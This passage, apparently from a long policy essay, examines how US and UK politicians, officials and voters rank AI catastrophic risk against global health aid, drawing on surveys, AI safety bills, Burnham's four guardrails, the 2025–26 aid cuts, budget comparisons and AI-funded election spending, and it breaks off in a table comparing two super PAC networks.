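| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, although the narrowing was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for age, education and other traits. The overall rise is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Officials' expectations about particular effects of AI by 2050 did not change significantly, but the share expecting its overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Officials may have come to see AI as a matter for government because of ChatGPT, without much changing their expectations for the next few decades. Different people answered each time, so the survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

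Democratic and Republican officials gave similar answers about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of almost every policy. Across both waves, 72% of officials favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". Because this wording combines three aims, an official who cared only about biased hiring software could agree with it. More than half of officials said they would not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so their opinions may have changed considerably since 2023.

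### What congressional staff think voters want

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, which surveyed 129 state legislators, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan. In Congress, however, views now largely follow party lines, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, for which a reporter collected public statements and bills from as many members as possible. Democrats mostly want more safeguards, while Republicans mostly prefer to leave the industry alone. Public statements are a poor guide to private opinion, though, because members who disagree with their party's leaders have good reason to keep quiet.

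Senior congressional staff are easier to reach than members of Congress and can answer anonymously. In an April 2026 survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, the public affairs firm LSG asked them which three issues would be most important to Americans in November's midterm elections. Inflation and the cost of living came first at 93%, followed by the economy at 74% and health care at 37%. AI and data centres were chosen by 6% (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). Global health was not listed separately, though it may fall under "national security/foreign policy", which 23% chose.

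These figures describe what staff believe about voters. A chief of staff who was worried about extinction should still have answered "inflation" if that was what voters cared about. The staff figure of 6% was close to voters' own answers a few weeks later, when The Argument's poll found that 6% put AI among their top two issues, although staff could name three. Congressional offices therefore seem to have ignored AI as an election issue because they read the electorate correctly, at least until the warnings of September 2026.

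The sample is also small. The previous autumn, LSG polled 85 staffers, 41 Democrats and 44 Republicans, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025). If the April sample was about the same size, 6% is five people, and the parties differ on AI by one person. The gap on health care, which 55% of Democratic staff and 20% of Republican staff chose, is much too wide to attribute to the small sample, but the staffers presumably had domestic health care in mind.

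When pollsters do ask staff for their own opinions on AI, they tend to ask who should regulate it. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides polled preferred a mixture of federal and state regulation. In another of LSG's polls, most senior staff wanted Congress to take the lead. Punchbowl News reported this result under the headline *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, although lawmakers had not answered the survey. Aides influence the lawmakers they work for, but many are decades younger and none has to stand for election.

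### British MPs and the word "extinction"

YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023 for *MP survey 2023* (2023), commissioned by Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy. According to Carter, in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, 44% felt more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, 27% felt the reverse and 29% were unsure. Only 9% thought that AI's effects would be shared fairly across society. The topics included jobs, disinformation and credit scores, but not extinction. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on AI risk on 30 May, so nearly all the MPs must have answered before it made the news.

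The published party breakdown covers views on regulators. UK Tech News (2023) reported that just 6% of MPs (7% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour members) believed existing regulators had the skills to govern AI. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* adds that 69% lacked confidence in them. The two main parties evidently agreed, but sceptical MPs may have wanted a new regulator or thought the job impossible. Only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for society.

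A random sample of 108 out of 650 MPs has a margin of error of about nine points, and the margin within each party is larger. Interviewing even 100 MPs took Savanta nearly five weeks for *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), a survey on another subject, and interviewing 40 members of the Scottish Parliament took almost three months. Savanta weights its results by party, region, age, length of service and the safety of the member's seat, but weighting can't correct for a difference in outlook between the MPs who answer surveys and those who never do. The 2023 poll is also out of date because the 2024 general election replaced much of the House of Commons.

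The best evidence on how British politicians respond to talk of extinction comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. Between September 2024 and February 2026, it gave 140 introductory briefings to members of the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, or to their staff. It asked them to support a statement that begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. Early on, several MPs and staffers predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026).

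The insiders who made that prediction were wrong about their colleagues. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because signing felt riskier when hardly anyone else had. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and progress became much easier. This suggests that some politicians had stayed silent for fear of looking odd, and that an anonymous poll in 2024 might have found more concern than they expressed in speeches. But the briefings may also have created new concern, and nobody measured opinions beforehand.

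García Martínez noticed little difference between parties. A politician's reaction depended more on whether they had a background in computer science, had worked on problems that need international cooperation, such as climate change, or had a child working in the technology industry. This is one campaigner's impression, based on people who had agreed to meet, but it fits the close agreement between Conservative and Labour MPs in the 2023 poll.

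Signing also committed them to less than it might seem. The statement reports that experts *have called* extinction a priority, then asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It doesn't mention spending. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that over 70 MPs and peers backed a more demanding request in September 2026, for the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government turned it down. Westminster's two houses have well over a thousand members, so the signatories of either text are a small minority. ControlAI also did not test a version without the word "extinction". In tests on the public, warnings about extinction did worse than other messages about AI, and a milder statement might have won over more politicians too.

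### AI and infectious disease in one list

Leaders rated AI and disease on the same scale in two international surveys. The newer one is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. In August and September 2025, the Forum asked more than 1,300 people in business, universities, government, international organisations and civil society to rate the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over the next two years and the next ten. The table shows the rankings of AI, the risks closest to global health, and two other risks for comparison.

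| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
| Decline in health and well-being | 31 | 28 |

In the World Economic Forum's survey, infectious disease ranks slightly above AI as a risk over two years, but AI ranks 17 places above infectious disease over ten. No other risk climbs as far between the two rankings. The Forum suggests that respondents either thought the danger from AI was still distant or counted its present harms under other headings, such as misinformation. AI probably climbs because respondents thought the danger was distant. Misinformation still ranks fourth over ten years, so if respondents had been counting AI's harms under misinformation, AI's long-term rank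 should have been low as well.

Politicians may give more weight to the two-year ranking than to the ten-year one. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, and Shulman and Thornley noted that politicians gain little by working to prevent a catastrophe. But research and regulation take years to have an effect, so someone who believes the ten-year ranking has a reason to spend money now.

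When the Forum asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% of respondents chose AI, which put it eighth, and 1% chose infectious diseases. AI ranked higher on this question than on the other, where it came thirtieth, because a few dozen very worried people can raise a risk's rank here but have little effect on an average of more than a thousand responses.

These results do not show that the world's leaders would fund AI safety ahead of deworming. "Adverse outcomes" of AI include job losses and threats to international security as well as extinction risks. The Forum defines a global risk as something that could harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so most respondents would have taken "infectious diseases" to mean the next pandemic rather than the worms and malaria that affect poor countries every year. Only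 124 respondents, about a tenth of the total, worked in government, compared with 495 in business.

The *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) puts the two much closer together. It draws on a 2024 survey of more than 1,100 people in governments, companies, civil society and universities in 136 countries. The UN combined their ratings of likelihood and severity into an importance score for each of 28 risks. A new pandemic ranked 12th with 32.1 and AI ranked 17th with 31.0. Scores ranged from 37.2 for inaction on climate change to 23.4 for an event in space. The UN grouped AI with other "frontier technologies", which may have lowered its score, since those technologies ranked only 25th over ten years in the Forum's survey, where they were a separate item.

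The surveys agree more on timing. In the UN survey, 42% of respondents expected AI and frontier technologies to start seriously harming a large part of humanity between 2025 and 2031, a higher share than for any other risk, and 41% expected the same of a new pandemic. This fits the Forum's finding that respondents saw AI as a minor risk over two years but a severe one over ten. The UN's respondents also thought international institutions were slightly less prepared for both risks than for the average risk.

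Rankings differed somewhat by region. Respondents in North Africa and Western Asia and in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia ranked AI among the top ten risks, but those in Europe and North America and in sub-Saharan Africa did not. Respondents in sub-Saharan Africa ranked a new pandemic higher than those in any other region did. Many of the best-known global health programmes work in sub-Saharan Africa, and leaders there might object if donors moved money from fighting disease to AI.

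### Leaders compared with the public

Researchers often survey the public instead of leaders because it is cheaper. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of AI and national security, surveyed 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries and justified this by citing research that found the public is often a good proxy for elites. It added that this holds especially when there is no theoretical reason to expect the two groups to differ. On AI there are several reasons to expect a difference, including party discipline, lobbying by technology companies and leaders' better access to experts.

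American politicians seem more divided by party over AI regulation than their voters are. In a public survey reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 58% wanted strict government regulation, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. Rutgers found a party gap of only five points on a similar question in August 2026. Among local officials in 2023, the gap was 16 points on the milder question of whether government should regulate AI at all, and Congress is now plainly divided. The dates and wording differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The agreement among voters may not last, because research that Hatz and colleagues cite found that people tend to follow their own party's leaders on polarised issues.

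Leaders may also take AI more seriously than the public when they look further ahead. When YouGov asked about the most likely causes of human extinction in August 2025, the month the Forum began its survey, more Americans chose a pandemic than AI. The Forum's respondents ranked AI well above infectious disease over the next ten years. However, the two groups answered different questions, and the UN's respondents agreed with the American public that a pandemic was the greater danger.

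Politicians may not answer any of these questions frankly. In 2024, some would have hidden a fear of extinction to avoid ridicule. Since September 2026, others may have exaggerated their fear because their voters are worried, while Republicans who share it have a reason to hide it, because their president dismisses it. Anonymity helps only if politicians trust the pollster. Researchers can get round this with a list experiment. Half the respondents say how many of four harmless statements they agree with, without saying which, and the other half do the same with a sensitive fifth statement added. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the fifth. With 100 MPs, though, the margin of error would be about 40 percentage points either way.

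## What governments have proposed and funded

Bills and budgets are public commitments that opponents can attack, whereas politicians may hide their views from pollsters. In 2025 and 2026, American and British politicians proposed strict regulation of AI, often because they feared that people would lose control of it, while both governments cut health aid. The AI proposals and the aid cuts were made for different reasons and involved different funds.

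### American politicians who fear losing control of AI

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist and now a broadcaster on the populist right, agree on little, but both have called for limits on AI development. Sanders wrote in late 2025 that superintelligent AI could escape human control and threaten the entire human race. He listed this among several dangers, including lost jobs and the growing power of a few billionaires, and called for a halt to building new data centres. In October 2025 Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. He has complained that opening a nail salon in Washington involves more rules than building the most dangerous technology in history. Both men also attack technology billionaires, the only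 theme that appealed to both Green and Reform voters in the UK Compass survey.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have worked together on AI since 2023. Blumenthal's reasons have changed since then. At a hearing in May 2023, he quoted an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". But the bill that he and Hawley introduced in September 2025 named loss of control as a danger in its own right. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems and bar companies from releasing one without taking part in the testing. Hawley, who objects to the industry more broadly, told a conservative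 conference that month that AI leaders' hopes of transcending human limits were incompatible with American ideals and bad for working people.

After the warnings of September 2026, the two senators pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Both senators had been making their case for years, so public attention may well have mattered more than any new argument.

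These four politicians mostly describe a danger to people who are alive now, or to their children. None relies on Bostrom's argument that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Their speeches are closer to what Alexander recommended, although they usually mention jobs and corporate power along with the risk of death, as the message tests suggest they should.

### Trump's words and his administration's actions

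In September 2026, Trump rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. His main reason is competition, since American and Chinese companies lead the field and the White House is wary of any rule that might make the American ones lose their lead. Vice-President JD Vance had made a similar case in Paris in February 2025, saying that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

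Someone could accept that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and still think it would be worse for China to build the most powerful systems first. Trump has made this argument, and he has also doubted that the danger is real. Better evidence of danger might answer the doubt, but the concern about China calls for an agreement that China would also keep.

His officials have been less dismissive than he has. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates their shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. For months before that, administration officials had played down the national security risks and concentrated on stopping states from passing their own AI safety laws. By October, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the White House had set up a Super Intelligence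 Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the force gave the developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It adds that a proposed law requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model would, in effect, formalise the administration's current approach.

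The president calls the warnings a hoax, but his administration already supervises new models closely. Concern about hacking probably explains much of this. Hacking by known enemies is a familiar threat, and Republican voters liked security measures more than Democrats did in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Some Republicans in Congress go further. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House committee on energy and commerce, supports a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue", which is meant to address loss of control and would do little about China.

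### Three bills in Congress

At the start of December 2026, none of the three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI had become law. The oldest grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The draft would have overridden many state laws on AI. Bullock considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding those laws would make it do more harm than good.

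Obernolte and Trahan tried again with a narrower bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would have required large developers to publish information about their models, submit to independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that called the bill unusually promising, it would have overridden new state laws on those subjects but left states in charge of most uses of AI.

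Obernolte, a Republican, presents such rules as good for the AI industry as well as for public safety. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he says the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. His co-sponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill would apply only to the handful of companies building the most advanced systems.

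Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House. That autumn, Trahan produced a revised FRONTIER Act that would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

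All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The table, based on a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, shows where they differ.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
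| Who would test the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Binding safety rules | No federal standards | A licence before any release | Federal standards that models must meet |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to the fear of losing control of AI. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Together these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

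Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, and they plainly want Congress to act. But they point out that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the two bills that only Democrats sponsor. But the president has rejected slowing down, and any bill will still need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

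One Republican sponsor is weak evidence that the parties agree. But the earlier FRONTIER Act had equal numbers of sponsors from each party, and the disagreement since then has been more about how strict the rules should be and whether states may add their own than about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. This matches polling from 2026, in which voters in both parties wanted regulation but Democrats were more worried.

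### Burnham's call for human control

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister in 2026, has gone further than Trump in accepting the warnings. He told the United Nations that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global standards for advanced AI. Trump had promised at the same event a few hours earlier to resist such limits.

On 30 November Burnham set out his position before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four principles, or "guardrails", that he wants other countries to accept:

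- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI should serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

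Burnham hopes to turn these into an international "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. None of this binds companies yet. The prime minister has asked developers to be open and offered them help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

The institute supplied his main evidence. In a letter that Burnham had asked it to publish, its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. They also warned that "there is no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will work on much more capable systems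 (Self 2026, *Burnham*). They added that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it had begun, which is a reason to prepare before the evidence is conclusive.

Burnham also pointed to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Participants in Engagious's dial tests had found catastrophic risk more believable after hearing about a real incident, and Burnham's speech followed the same order, moving from the cyberattack to a possible future loss of control over AI. However, an attack by people who use AI is weak evidence that AI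 will escape human control.

He based his case on control, security and the need for elected governments to shape the technology, not on future generations. He told MPs that he did not want to create a sense that "all is doom", and he gave similar weight to the benefits, especially in health research and productivity. His language was moderate for a warning about machines that nobody can control, perhaps because he needs to persuade both Washington and the AI companies. He said that people in leading laboratories had told him they were worried too and thought governments needed to intervene.

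The parties showed little sign of disagreement in the session. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Rishi Sunak, his Conservative predecessor, with setting up the institute in 2023. Byrne, a Labour MP, said the principles echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier, but asked whether the companies would follow them. He noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. That case is a fair test of Burnham's second principle, which governments would have little power to enforce under a voluntary agreement.

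### Pressure from other British parties

Politicians from several parties wanted stronger measures before Burnham spoke. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be "a global priority" and said it should be *the* global priority. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), which reproduces the debate, records that he had help with the speech from ControlAI, the group that briefs politicians on superintelligence. His one-word change turned a statement compatible with any amount of global health spending into a claim that AI comes first. Fairfax's speech is the clearest example of a politician making that claim, but he did not suggest which other spending should be reduced.

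The Liberal Democrats criticised the government for delay. Early in 2026, one of their peers pointed out in the Lords that Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, according to Westminster Brief. After 18 months the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law. In September the Green Party responded to the insiders' warnings with a five-point plan that included a global AI regulator and a legal ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Radio Royal reported that the party saw a crackdown on technology companies as a new political priority. The Greens already campaign against large corporations, and existential risk strengthens their case.

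The most demanding proposal came from Burnham's own party. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. He used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP propose a law in a short speech, and such bills rarely pass without government support. A group of MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to back the bill, but he did not. Stan reports that the signatories ranged from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a unionist who led the Northern Ireland government.

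Other supporters of a ban compare AI with nuclear weapons. A former Defence Secretary who once thought nuclear war was the greatest danger to humanity wrote for RUSI, a defence think tank, that superintelligence is a threat on the same scale. Many Americans who rejected the 2023 statement did so because they thought AI was less dangerous than nuclear war. Someone who has been responsible for nuclear weapons may be better able to answer them than a scientist or a company head.

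The government has sounded less united than Burnham's statement suggests. In September Louise Haigh, a minister, was preparing to urge governments to listen to the experts' concerns. Two weeks later the minister for AI complained of too much gloom in Westminster and wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Burnham's four principles are close to that middle way, since they acknowledge the danger but do not ban anyone from building the technology.

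Appeals to future generations were rare in Britain too. One exception is LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), whose full title adds "and those to come". Even this article soon turns to present-day voters, beginning its case with risks to British citizens and saying that people do not want machines cleverer than themselves. It mentions later generations in the ordinary way that politicians do when discussing public debt and the climate, without relying on how many people might live in the distant future.

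### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Health aid lost funding as AI rose on the political agenda. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on foreign aid, arguing that the aid system did not serve American interests and often worked against American values. In March his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the administration had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency. In July the State Department took over the rest, and Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid it had already approved.

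The administration gave other reasons for particular cuts. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in June 2025 that America would stop contributing to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and accused it of neglecting vaccine safety. In a strategy published that September, the State Department complained that too much health aid went on consultants and overheads and too little on medicines and front-line staff. It proposed agreements under which poor countries would gradually take over paying for their own programmes. This proposal is a more serious argument than the claim that aid is waste, and many supporters of aid also want poor countries' governments to pay for more of their own health care. But a gradual transfer is hard to reconcile with cancelling most programmes within weeks.

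For the 2026 budget year, the administration asked Congress for about $3.8 billion for global health. It proposed ending funding for neglected tropical diseases, which include gut worms and schistosomiasis, arguing that such programmes did not make Americans safer. Congress rejected most of the proposed cut and provided about $9.4 billion, roughly 6% less than the year before.

Britain cut aid to spend more on defence, chiefly in response to Russia. Starmer announced the two-fifths cut in February 2025, to take full effect by 2027. He said he was not happy to do it, whereas the Trump administration presented its cuts as an achievement. Most of the British public supported the decision. Britain then promised Gavi £1.25 billion for 2026 to 2030, down from £1.65 billion for the previous five years. Its three-year pledge to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, fell from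 £1 billion to £850 million. Both pledges shrank by less than the overall aid budget, which suggests that ministers, like the voters who wanted to spare Gavi, protected health more than other kinds of aid.

Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the American cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. Their estimate, the best known, is based on the relationship between death rates and USAID funding in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021, adjusted for other influences such as income and education. In 2026, Echelon showed American voters a lower estimate of over nine million deaths.

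These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Countries that received more aid may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure, so something else may have saved some of the lives they credit to USAID. The forecast of 14 million deaths also assumes that the deepest cuts last and that nobody else replaces the lost aid. Congress has kept most of the health budget, so the true number could be much lower if the administration spends the money, though even a tenth of the forecast would be 1.4 million deaths.

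If only people alive today count, 14 million deaths are roughly as bad in expectation as a 0.17-percentage-point increase in the chance that everyone dies. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points on their cautious assumption. If the estimate from *The Lancet* is right, keeping health aid could therefore do more good for people now alive than their package, at a small fraction of the price. A longtermist would still give extinction far more weight.

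### Health aid and AI safety budgets

No prominent politician in the United States or Britain appears to have proposed moving money from global health to AI safety. The two are funded separately. In the United States, Congress funds health aid through its State Department bill and CAISI through its Commerce Department bill, and different subcommittees write the two bills. In Britain, the Foreign Office spends most of the health aid, while the AI Security Institute is part of the department for science and technology. The money that Starmer took from aid went to defence.

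| Purpose | Amount | Period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American global health aid (main account) | About $9.4 billion | 2026 budget year | Congress |
| American AI safety institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2024 budget year | Congress |
| British pledges to Gavi and the Global Fund | About £530 million a year | From 2026 | British government |
| British AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | 2025 | The institute |

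On these figures, America spends more than 900 times as much on global health as on its public AI safety body, and Britain spends about eight times as much. Both ratios would be higher if the table included all of Britain's health aid and the health work of other American departments.

The AI figures are similarly incomplete because they leave out research grants, military work on AI security and the time of officials elsewhere. The Prime Minister's Office also announced that the November 2026 Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks with AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The announcement gave no separate figure for testing AI. A hospital firewall, for example, does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control, so the £700 million should not count as spending on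 existential risk.

Governments spend little on AI safety, even by the standards of people who do not accept longtermism. Shulman and Thornley's package included up to $10 billion for AI safety over ten years. That is up to $1 billion a year, a hundred times the American figure in the table. Britain, with a much smaller economy, spends more through its institute than the United States does through CAISI. This is consistent with Burnham's greater willingness to talk about the danger, though Sunak's government founded the British institute well before the current rise in concern.

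### Why spending is a poor measure of priority

To fight malaria, a government has to buy nets and medicines or pay someone else to do so, but it can act on AI risk by passing a law. Companies then pay for much of the testing, audits and delays, which never appear in a public budget. The Super Intelligence Force's order to hire outside auditors costs taxpayers very little, but it may cost a company millions of dollars. A complete ban on superintelligence, the most ambitious measure anyone has proposed, might need less public money than a small vaccination programme.

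Rules still need some public money to work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out, which depends on having enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model. The institute also suggests that, with only about five companies at the frontier, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act takes that approach and would presumably require many more government experts than the other two bills. If Congress passed the act but left CAISI's budget at $10 million, the law would be much weaker than it appeared.

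The greatest drawbacks of AI regulation may not appear in any government budget. Slower development could delay new medicines and economic growth, and it could help a rival country catch up. Trump objects to these drawbacks when he rejects limits on AI, and Burnham had them in mind when he insisted on keeping the benefits. How much of those benefits a government is willing to give up would be a fairer measure of its concern about AI risk than spending. By that standard, a law that slowed AI development would show a higher priority than a large research grant. Burnham's compact will show little until countries agree to something that their own companies dislike.

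Health aid is easy to cut when a government wants to save money, because its benefits go mainly to foreigners and its costs show up clearly in the national accounts. The Trump administration cut it within weeks of taking office, and Britain chose to cut it in stages by 2027. Cancelling an AI safety rule would save a government almost nothing, so pressure to remove one is more likely to come from the companies that have to obey it.

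## Candidates and campaign money in elections

Voting is a stricter test of support than answering a poll, because voters must choose one candidate over the others. Three candidates with ties to AI safety have run for the US Congress with millions of dollars in outside support, one in 2022 and two in 2026. Two lost and one won, but voters' views on AI probably did not decide any of the races.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon, 2022

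Carrick Flynn, who came from the effective altruism movement, had co-founded the AI governance centre GovAI and written with Bostrom about policy on superintelligent AI. In February 2022 he entered the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon, but he did not run on AI. *Carrick Flynn*, a profile on a website for effective altruists, lists fixing Congress, building a green economy and preventing pandemics among his main themes.

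Most of the money behind Flynn came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Monahan (2022) reported in *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* that national super PACs spent more than $13 million trying to elect him. Protect Our Future, funded largely by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent over $11 million of this. A committee linked to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, added nearly $1 million. Flynn came second of nine candidates with 13,052 votes, which works out to about $1,000 of outside spending per vote. The winner, state representative Andrea Salinas, got 26,101 votes.

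People who followed the race disagree about why Flynn lost. The Oregon columnist Stapilus (2022) argued in *Oregon primary election results provide a lesson in party politics* that a party's voters tend to nominate whoever most resembles the party's core. Salinas was an established local Democrat, while Flynn had moved back to Oregon only in 2020 and had never held office. The blogger Klee, who sympathises with effective altruism, also stressed Flynn's inexperience and thought the movement had badly mishandled its first attempt at electoral politics.

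Opponents and a local newspaper focused on the cryptocurrency money. They also pointed out that Flynn had voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections. But Bankman-Fried gave $1 million to $2 million each to several more experienced candidates that year, and some won even though their rivals also called them tools of the crypto industry. The money may have hurt Flynn more than them because voters knew little else about him. One local Democratic organiser recalled that people still found his history and platform unclear after more advertising than anyone there had seen before. Another possible reason is that voters tolerate $2 million from a billionaire but not $11 million. The FTX scandal can't explain the result, because the company collapsed six months later.

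Flynn's opponents said little about his work on AI or his links to effective altruism, so the race is weak evidence about how voters would react to either. Someone who agreed with Gleiberman might see the campaign's focus on pandemics as another case of leading with a popular cause. But Flynn did work on pandemic preparedness, and pandemics are one of the dangers that people concerned with existential risk want to prevent.

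### Two networks of AI money

By 2026 people in the AI industry were funding rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) compares the two networks' finances and their records in the primaries up to early July.

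| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Money raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Record of candidates it backed | 25 won, 1 lost, 2 had yet to face voters | 10 won, 1 lost |

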